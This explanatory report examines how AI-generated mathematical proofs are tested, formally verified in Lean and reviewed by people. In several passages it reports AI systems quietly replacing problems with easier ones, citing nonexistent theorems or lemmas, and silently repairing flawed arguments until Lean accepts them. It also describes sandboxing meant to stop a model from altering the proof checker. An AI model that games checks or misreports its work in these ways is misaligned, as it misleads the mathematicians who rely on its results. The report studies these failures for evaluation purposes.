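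Some of the failures would have been hard for a non-expert to spot. One system set out to prove the opposite of a true statement. Another relied on a lemma that it attributed to published papers, but the papers do not seem to contain it, and the referees constructed a counterexample. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, so a reader can't treat detail as a sign of correctness. OpenAI instructed its model, "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". This may have helped the model solve more problems, but it discouraged it from admitting failure, so the round is a poor guide to how the model behaves when it is free to give up.

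An answer could get a passing grade without settling the question. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted sums of random zeros and ones always holds. The contributors could prove it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/*k* for every positive whole number *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged these results correct and new, but the inequality remains unproved for most values of *p* between 10⁻⁴⁶ and 1/3.

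Even when the answer to a test problem is kept secret, a method for finding it may already be published. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. All three passing solutions adapted his earlier proof, and two did not cite it. Adapting a proof is useful, but a model that can do so may have much less success on an open problem with no closely related result in the literature.

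First Proof (2026) published the results of its third round on October 14. Jiang and colleagues cite this report for its separate scores on correctness, exposition and attribution. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and 30 reviewers again graded anonymized answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, answers scoring 0.5 or above counted as correct, and unanswered problems scored zero. The base models below come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

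| System | Main base model | Answers submitted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. The answers were correct more often than they were well cited. Reviewers found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Humanize, the only entry that solved none of the problems, used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

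The organizers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no good answer. If a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, for example, a system would gain on average from answering only when its chance of being right was above 50%. Siege was the only system that left problems blank, and two of the five answers it submitted were wrong. Its precision, the share of submitted answers that were correct, was lower than that of GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem. Leaving problems blank raises precision only when a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and five answers are too few to establish whether Siege can.

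Three of the five systems used GPT-6 Astra. The model alone, given a single prompt, got seven answers right at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, which added a harness, got nine right for $1,888. MerLean, which also used a second OpenAI model, got four. A developer that tests only its model therefore doesn't know the reliability of the full pipeline that produces the results it announces.

Ten problems are too few to estimate a solve rate precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 56% to almost 100% with nine correct answers, and 35% to 93% with seven. Comparisons between rounds are even less certain. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems in October than in June, but the problems, page limit, scoring and base models had all changed.

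### Open problems that a program can grade

OEIS Open, Adamczewski's test on 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, uses a program to check the Lean proofs, so it needs no referees. Adamczewski also ran models with a higher spending limit on 100 of the conjectures, chosen at random.

| Model | Conjectures | Spending limit for each | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
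| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |

In the $50 runs, resolving a conjecture cost an average of $6 for GPT-5.5, $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, and never more than $47. These averages evidently exclude failed attempts. If each of Opus's 345 failed attempts cost the full $50, its whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

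A model that can run commands on a computer might cheat, for example by altering the proof checker. Adamczewski therefore lets only the text of the proof leave the model's environment. A clean copy of Lean compiles it elsewhere, and a separate program confirms that it proves the original statement without extra assumptions. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus's results with another program, the total fell from 147 to 144. That program rejected proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had a defect, and accepted two proofs that the original checker had lacked the resources to verify.

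The conjectures are an unusual sample of mathematics. Google's Gemini picked them from 2,649 candidates and was told to avoid famous problems, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult did not raise the solve rate, although a literature search might well help on problems in areas with more developed theory. OEIS Open can't measure how often a model's ordinary written proofs are right. A model may have a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. The checker rejects wrong arguments, but nobody counts how many of them looked convincing.

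Some open problems ask for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that may be very hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski describes two collections of such problems. FrontierMath Open Problems contains 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program. HorizonMath contains 101, some of which ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal. Its program compares a proposed formula with the decimal value, and an AI judge rejects formulas that just write out the digits. A formula that matches many digits may still be wrong, so HorizonMath treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

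A program that recognizes a suitable graph cannot confirm that no such graph exists. FrontierMath Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45 of them and would appear to fail on up to 40%. The checking programs can also have faults. Two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs might not have recognized correct solutions. The larger limitation is that these tests have to leave out most research problems, because those call for a proof of a general statement.

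Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that its makers considered especially interesting and difficult. Mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. The count includes solutions found without AI, so it does not measure any one model's performance. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI can avoid this by comparing models only on problems that were still open at their training cutoffs, but each new solution leaves fewer problems for such comparisons.

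Answer keys can contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites an Epoch AI review that found errors in 42% of the problems in the original FrontierMath, a separate test whose problems have known short answers. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. To guard against such errors in its second round, First Proof had each human solution refereed by an expert beforehand, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

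### Tests by the builders of the systems

Google DeepMind's run of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems comes closer to what a developer faces before a bulk release, because nobody had an answer key and most answers were in prose. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers. People graded 200 of these and found that 13 correctly answered the question as intended, while another 50 were correct under some other reading of it. Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, less than 2% of the answers its verifier passed. Some of the 700 problems already had published solutions, and Jiang and colleagues note that the study distinguishes contributions involving existing literature from other progress.

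Formal proofs would have caught some of these failures. In the Lean community (2026) chat archive, Joseph Myers points out that an AI system that formalized its own work could help separate the 137 wrong answers from the 63 technically correct ones. Formalization would help much less in deciding whether the 63 proved anything interesting. People had to judge that, and specialists were scarce. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to cut the list to 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists.

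Aletheia's true solve rate may be higher than 13 out of 700. The verifier may have rejected correct answers among the other 488, which people did not grade in the same way, and the initial graders may have discarded some correct answers too.

QED is an open-source system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) had seven experts propose 18 research projects that were unsolved, as far as the experts knew, and would be publishable if solved. Having the experts pose the questions also helps with misreadings, because the person judging the answer knows what was meant. QED's checking agents see the problem and the finished proof, but not the reasoning that led to it. Before checking the proof's steps, they compare its problem statement word by word with the original and check its citations. An and colleagues added these checks because models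 had quietly changed problems into easier ones and cited theorems that did not exist.

QED solved five of the 18 projects without human help during the runs. The experts who had proposed the projects confirmed that the five results were correct, new and nontrivial. In one configuration, QED's checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with it every time.

An and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but they measured the checker's precision, not the share of wrong proofs that it passes. If the 17 proofs were independent, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is probably weaker than that, since QED solved only five projects and so several of the 17 are presumably proofs of the same result.

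This is still a much better record than Aletheia's 13 out of 200. QED used a newer model, its problems came from people who could vouch for their wording, and its checker looked specifically for altered statements. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. An and colleagues also leave out details of some failures because mathematicians are still working on the problems, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard the 13 unsolved projects were.

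### Which tests a developer could run before publishing

| Test | Could the model have seen the answer? | Who chose the problems | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Not before the answers came out | Mathematicians, after trials on AI models | Informal discussion in February, then two or three referees per answer |
| OEIS Open | Only if its training data include later solutions | Gemini, from 2,649 conjectures | Software |
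| FrontierMath Open Problems, HorizonMath | Only if its training data include later solutions | People looking for answers that are easy to check | Software, with an AI judge in HorizonMath |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | Yes, where a published solution had gone unnoticed | Nobody: all 700 listed as open | An AI verifier, then people |
| QED | Not as far as the experts knew | Experts in each field | An AI checker, then the same experts |

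A developer can run OEIS Open on an internal model right away, because the problems and the grading code are public. At the limits Adamczewski used, the full set would cost at most $24,600 and the subset $20,000. A developer would learn how often its model can produce a formal proof, but not how far to trust a fifty-page proof in prose. The developer could repeat the test with every new version.

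First Proof comes closer to addressing that question, but since June its formal rounds have accepted only models that the public can use. So the October round could not test the internal model behind OpenAI's October release, which drew on about 4,000 attempted problems, according to Liu. Old First Proof problems are a poor substitute, since the solutions are online and a newer model may have trained on them. Experts would also still have to grade the answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on the October problems, using a language model to compare the results with the published answers but not to review the proofs. Such a comparison reveals almost nothing when a problem asks for a proof of a given statement.

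A developer could instead commission a private round with the same design. Mathematicians would supply problems they had solved but not published, an outside body would hold the answers, and referees would grade the internal model's proofs without knowing where they came from. The outside body matters because contributors may not want to give unpublished work to an AI company. This concern has a precedent, as Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

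The private problems should be mixed in with the open ones and go through the same pipeline, so that the model can't treat them differently and the developer's own reviewers don't know which are which. Suppose the pipeline approves 20 answers to the private problems and the referees find all 20 correct. At 95% confidence, the error rate among approved answers to problems of that kind is below 14%. This would take 40 to 60 referee reports if each answer had two or three referees, as in First Proof. The error rate for open problems could still be higher, for the reasons given earlier.

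To measure that rate directly, the developer has to have experts grade answers to the open problems, as Google DeepMind did with Aletheia. This is slow and takes time the experts could spend doing mathematics, but it tests the answers the developer wants to publish.

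## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean can check a proof line by line in place of experts, once a person or an AI system has written both the statement and the proof in its language. The check is much stricter than a referee's, but it covers less than people often assume.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean proofs usually consist of tactics, which are instructions such as "use induction on *n*" or "simplify both sides". Lean expands them into a complete record of the argument, including the rule or earlier theorem that justifies each step. The kernel checks this record and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of Lean's logic. Jiang and colleagues point out that the tactics needn't be reliable, because the kernel checks their output. The proof's author needn't be reliable either. Even if a language model writes the proof by guessing, the kernel will still reject it if any step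 is invalid.

The kernel takes a few statements, the axioms, as true without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof merge equivalent objects, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Authors can add other axioms. They can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. This is useful for sketching a long argument, but it means a file can compile without proving its theorem. To rule this out, a reader can have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. The list reveals any `sorry`, even one in a lemma thousands of lines away.

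Machine-checked proofs differ in how much a reader has to take on trust. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) verifies, up to that bound, the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice. The proof splits the search into 3,524 pieces, each checked by the kernel, and uses only the three standard axioms. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) requires more trust. Because the computations were large, its proof relies on 25 checking programs run outside the kernel, so a reader also has to trust Lean's compiler. It also adds two results from the literature as axioms. The paper lists all of this, and any developer that publishes a formal proof could do the same.

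Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. A statement about the Riemann zeta function, for example, can use Mathlib's definition of that function, which relies on Mathlib's definition of the complex numbers. Many people have used these definitions in other proofs, and a wrong one would probably have kept somebody from proving a known fact. When Mathlib lacks a concept, the author has to define it, and the new definition hasn't been tested by use in other people's proofs.

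### Comparing the proof with a separate statement

A project that compiles without errors may still be a fake. Its author could define "RiemannHypothesis" as the statement that 1 equals 1, or alter the local copy of Mathlib. Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, guards against such tricks. Epoch AI uses it to grade answers to its Erdős problems, and the procedure goes roughly like this:

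1. Somebody other than the model writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles this file and the submission in an isolated environment.
3. It compares the two statements, and every definition they depend on, and rejects the submission if anything differs.
4. It rejects any axiom that the graders have not allowed, which excludes `sorry`.
5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

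As in Adamczewski's test, nothing the model changes in its own working environment can affect the check. The graders still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Running the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote from scratch, often in another programming language, can reduce this risk. Two such kernels are less likely to share a coding error than two language models are to make the same mistake, but a flaw in the rules they implement would affect both. Neither kernel checks whether the proved statement is the one mathematicians care about.

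### A correct proof of the wrong statement

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the limit briefly: "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* from 2 upward, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions 1/*x*, 1/*y* and 1/*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers. Here is a natural attempt to write this in Lean, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and":

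```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
  ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
    4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it isn't the conjecture. Because all the variables are natural numbers, Lean uses whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For every *n* above 4, choosing *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. In the remaining cases, 4/2 is 2, which is 1 + 1 + 0, and 4/3 and 4/4 are both 1, which is 1 + 0 + 0. A model could prove this "theorem" in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Comparator would accept it too if the trusted file contained the same mistake. The author can fix the statement by writing `(4 : ℚ)` instead of `4`, which makes Lean use fractions.

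Lean also gives every division by zero the value 0. If the formal statement used fractions but didn't require *x*, *y* and *z* to be positive, a term could be 0, leaving a sum of two fractions. That slip is harmless here, because 1/*y* = 1/(*y*+1) + 1/(*y*(*y*+1)) turns any sum of two into a sum of three, but someone has to work that out. Subtraction of natural numbers can cause a similar error, since Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

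A default value can hide the fact that an object doesn't exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, define a number as the smallest one with a certain property, but no natural number has that property. Lean's function for the smallest element returns 0 when no number qualifies, so a formal version of their text compiles as if the number existed.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems, reports that most defects arise in translating the informal problem into Lean. Reviewers can't always agree on what a faithful translation is. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers rejected 54 statements that newer AI models had written and Lean had compiled, but Lean then proved four of these equivalent to versions the reviewers had accepted. In another case, the source statement was false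 because it lacked a condition, and the reviewers accepted a literal translation but rejected one that added the condition.

Mistranslation can also affect a whole project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result, including Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which 56% of the target statements had supposedly been formalized. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

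Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one constant or condition and checking whether the proof still works, which would catch some of these mistakes. If 7 replaces 4 in the Erdős–Straus example, the intended claim is false for *n* = 2, because 7/2 is 3.5 and three fractions with numerator 1 add up to at most 3. The flawed Lean version is still provable because whole-number division makes 7/2 equal to 3. That would alert the author that the formula doesn't mean what it appears to.

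### The Navier–Stokes certificate

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that this can happen when a suitable smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, agents running on an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in another 17. Liu says the Lean certificate has about 230,000 lines.

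OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code accompanying the papers, covers this result and another on the related Euler equation. The Navier–Stokes part has two main theorems. The first states that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force in ordinary three-dimensional space for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The second states the same for a flow that repeats in space. These theorems correspond to options C and D in the official description of the prize problem.

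The formal statement of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result matched the problem's official wording, but that wording allowed an easier problem than the one most experts cared about, which no proof checker could have detected. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most groups were working on fluids with no outside force, while OpenAI's construction needs a very contrived one. Three mathematicians soon proved that the blowup disappears when the force is removed, so the method can't be extended to the unforced problem. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force, with its own Lean library.

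Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but object that it doesn't show the written proof is correct. Liu says the dispute is about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, which is a stronger objection than Bastounis and colleagues make.

In their simplest example, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The statement is true, but the proof used the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound. An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will tend to repair or replace a bad argument without telling anyone.

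Bastounis and colleagues found two places in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers where the written proof and the Lean code differ. One is an estimate for the solution φ of a linear equation *N*φ = *F* on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. The written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

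The reason lies in how each version adds up the waves that make up φ. To solve the equation, one divides the part of *F* with frequency *k* by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|). This costs one power of the frequency, and taking *m* derivatives costs *m* more. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its parts shrink at least as fast as |*k*|^−(*m*+4), so the terms of the sum shrink as

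|*k*|^(*m*+1) × |*k*|^−(*m*+4) = |*k*|^−3

A sum of such terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that requires |*k*|^−4, so the proof needs one more derivative.

The Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the stronger, four-derivative estimate, so this mismatch doesn't affect the theorem. Nor does it suggest an error in the paper, since the written calculation is short and is right if the bound on the divisor holds. But anyone who wants to cite the four-derivative estimate can't rely on Lean for it.

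The other, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions with the same data must be equal. The paper uses a published theorem about certain operators, the Riesz transforms, to bound a term involving the pressure by a quantity that measures the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, together with an inequality that brings in the gradient of the velocity difference. The resulting bound is different, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other. The Lean check could therefore miss a mistake in the paper's version of this step.

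Reed (2026), in a news article for El-Balad.com, quotes Hansen as saying that the team calls the written proof neither wrong nor correct. The headline refers to a "proof error", but the written proof and the Lean proof may both be valid. In the same article, Fabian Circelli complains that "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review." The Lean check is better evidence that the main theorem is true than peer review would be, but it does not replace peer review of the paper's lemmas, which other mathematicians may want to reuse. OpenAI describes its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers. That is accurate for the main theorems, but it could lead a reader to think that Lean had checked the written arguments too.

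Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can both translate every possible text faithfully and recognize every text it should refuse to translate. This is because whether a text defines the object it mentions can depend on whether some equation has a solution, and no program can decide this for all equations. The result doesn't stop a mathematician from establishing what one short statement means.

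Eigner and colleagues have responded by separating the two goals. They call a formal proof statement-faithful if it establishes exactly what the author claimed, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. By those definitions, the Navier–Stokes certificate is statement-faithful to the official problem but not argument-faithful to the paper. A statement-faithful proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but checking whether a particular derivation is right requires an argument-faithful one.

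*AIProver* (2026) builds the second goal into an AI system for formalization. Its agents must turn each intermediate lemma into a Lean lemma with a matching statement, use it where the written proof does, and keep the same case distinctions and constructions. They may automate routine steps but may not substitute a different argument. A Lean proof made this way is some evidence for the written one. However, the agents themselves judge whether the two proofs match, and Meta's textbook project is a reason for caution about leaving that judgment to AI.

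### Two short statements about the zeta function

A theorem with a very long proof can have a statement that a person can read in a few minutes. The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero has real part 1 or more, but for more than a century they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules out such zeros by putting a fixed upper limit, below 1, on the real parts of all the zeros.

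OpenAI's October release included a proof of such a result. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so a reader doesn't need to check a new definition of that function, but does need to check the order of the quantifiers. "There is a number σ below 1 such that every zero has real part at most σ" is the new theorem. "For every zero there is a number σ below 1 such that the zero's real part is at most σ" was already known in 1896. Both versions would compile, but a number theorist can tell them apart by reading the statement.

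The Riemann hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann result and sets the limit at 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, more than 70 times as many as the Navier–Stokes certificate has.

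The length did not make the statement harder to check. In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Lean community chat archive that the community was not yet equipped to deal with the growing number of AI-generated Lean proofs, but it needed about a day for this one. The community's checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The answers below come from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

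| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and confirmed with Comparator and a second tool that the proved theorem was identical |
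| Could the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? | Ran it through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, one of which examined 1,484,729 declarations |

Rubinstein also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities said they had full confidence in the proof.

Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The reader has more to check here, because those statements do not come from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and points out that one symbol matters a great deal. One function in the family is (1 − 2^−*s*) times the zeta function. The extra factor is zero at *s* = 2π*i*/log 2, whose real part is 0, so the hypothesis must cover only zeros with real part strictly above 0. Writing ≤ instead of < would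 have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. A mistake that made the statement too weak would have been more dangerous, because the proof checker would still have accepted the proof.

The formal proof justifies mathematicians in using the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. Other Lean projects can import the theorem and build on it without anyone having to read the 17 million lines.

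The formal proof is much less useful to someone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true or to adapt the method to another problem. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had used several AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, which derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. The guide reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. So even with the complete formal proof, an expert with AI help had not yet produced a complete argument for people to read.

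A readable proof isn't necessarily reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, that also set out to prove the hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Speed, cost and coverage

OpenAI's system produced 230,000 lines of finished Lean for the Navier–Stokes certificate in 17 hours, an average of more than 13,000 lines an hour. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer, at 13 million lines by Bastounis and colleagues' count. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

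Little is public about what this costs. In a comment under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post on the falling price of formalization, a reader guesses that the computing for the Navier–Stokes certificate cost $1–2 million. If that is roughly right, doing the same for hundreds of long papers would be a major expense for a developer. Short results can cost far less. Adamczewski's average was $6–10 for each resolved sequence conjecture. Some short results can also be checked quickly. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is a formula for a map, and confirming it only requires verifying some algebra and showing that the map sends two points to the same place. Liu reports that somebody had checked it in Isabelle, another proof checker, within a day.

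The work required to formalize a proof also depends on what the library already contains. Liu describes Mathlib as covering much of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial amount of graduate material. It has long been stronger in algebra and number theory than in geometry, topology and differential equations. Brian Nugent found that the system in Meta's project had proved exactly the parts of the algebraic geometry textbook that were already in Mathlib, and had failed on the rest. A more open way around such a gap is to assume published results as axioms and disclose this, as in the proof of the Morgan–Mullen conjecture. The Navier–Stokes code uses an easier theorem than the one cited in the written proof, perhaps also because of a gap in Mathlib.

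A developer can also add the background that Mathlib lacks. Torres cites a number theorist's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so much of its code is probably background of this kind. New proofs of known theorems add no risk, because the kernel checks them like any others. But a person has to check new definitions, such as those of velocity and pressure fields in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. If the main theorem depends on fifty new definitions in a specialized field, the few people able to check them may be the experts whose time the developer hoped to save.

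Large releases of results have so far been only partly formalized. OpenAI had formalized about 42% of the main results in its October release, leaving readers to check the rest. A Lean proof may also cover only a paper's main theorem and not its corollaries, numerical values or comparisons with earlier work. A label such as "verified in Lean" is therefore most useful when it names the theorem that Lean checked, the axioms the proof relies on and the person who compared the formal statement with the paper.

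## What human reviewers and AI checkers find in written proofs

Someone has to read the parts of an AI-generated paper that Lean has not checked. Mathematicians have reviewed a few such papers closely, and several teams have built AI checkers to do some of this reading.

### Nine mathematicians and one proof

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs is below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper.

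The paper has nine authors. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shortened proof that they have verified, and each adds comments. The argument uses the fact that two points are one unit apart when their difference, written as a complex number, has absolute value 1. The more such differences a grid allows, the more unit distances it contains. The model built its grids from number fields, which extend the fractions by the roots of a polynomial, and let the degree of the polynomial grow. In the shortened proof, a field of degree 2*f* gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f*/2 pairs at unit distance, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. If *B* is larger than *A*, the number of pairs is at least

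½ × *n*^(log *B* / log *A*)

and the exponent stays above 1 however large *n* becomes. In the reviewers' example the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess is tiny, but the conjecture rules out any fixed excess at all.

The reviewers also simplified the argument. The model had used many different primes and had to keep a measure of the field's complexity small in comparison. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, and the shortened version uses 101. The reviewers also traced the main ideas to earlier work. One counting step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and a 2021 paper had already constructed fields with a stronger property than the model needed. Letting the field's degree grow in a problem of this kind seems to be new.

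plby, in *Erdos90*, has published a Lean proof of the counterexample, so its correctness does not depend on nine readers alone. But the Lean proof would not have told anyone that one prime suffices or which ideas were already known.

Few AI proofs will get this much attention. The problem was famous enough to attract nine specialists, and their version of the proof is about four pages long. People had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to polish the model's text.

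### Eighteen reviews of ten results

The ten results OpenAI released on August 1, 2026 covered geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum information and several other fields. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, gives their length as 249 pages and the stated computing cost as about $2,000 for all ten. Each main result came with a Lean certificate, so reviewers could focus on the written proofs and on what was new.

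In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) summarize 18 reviews of individual results from a public project that they organized. They call something a confirmed error only if somebody has established a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample. A proof gap is a necessary step without enough justification, and an expository omission is something missing that a reader can easily restore. "Verification incomplete" means the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge.

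The reviews contain no confirmed error in any of the main results. However, they leave a good deal unchecked.

| Result | Reviews | What the reviewers left open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior of a sphere-packing bound in high dimensions | 2 | They did not rederive all the estimates |
| Bounds for codes and packings | 2 | Specialists should check the links to representation theory |
| A group that is not sofic | 2 | Conventions in the cited theorems need careful matching |
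| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Nobody wrote a second review |
| Lower bounds for the permanent | 3 | How much is new, and who deserves credit |
| Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | Nobody wrote a second review |
| Hardness of the closest vector problem | 2 | The paper abbreviates some calculations |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps are too compressed to check |
| A recursive coloring construction | 1 | Nobody wrote a second review |
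| Two further theorems in one chapter | 2 | The paper calls an optimization "direct" without showing it |

The reviews varied in depth. One reviewer of the sphere-packing result recalculated its main constant, ½ log₂(2π/*e*) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value, but accepted many of the estimates behind it. The proof that a non-sofic group exists (roughly, a group that simpler finite objects cannot approximate in a certain way) relies on theorems from the literature, which the reviewers did not prove again.

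One of the two reviewers of the proof of Ehrhart's conjecture, which sets a maximum volume for certain convex shapes, asked for minor revision. The other asked for major revision because the proof gives too little detail about several limits and about the conditions of a theorem it uses. This second reviewer had no counterexample, and Lean has accepted the main theorem, so the doubt mostly concerns the written argument.

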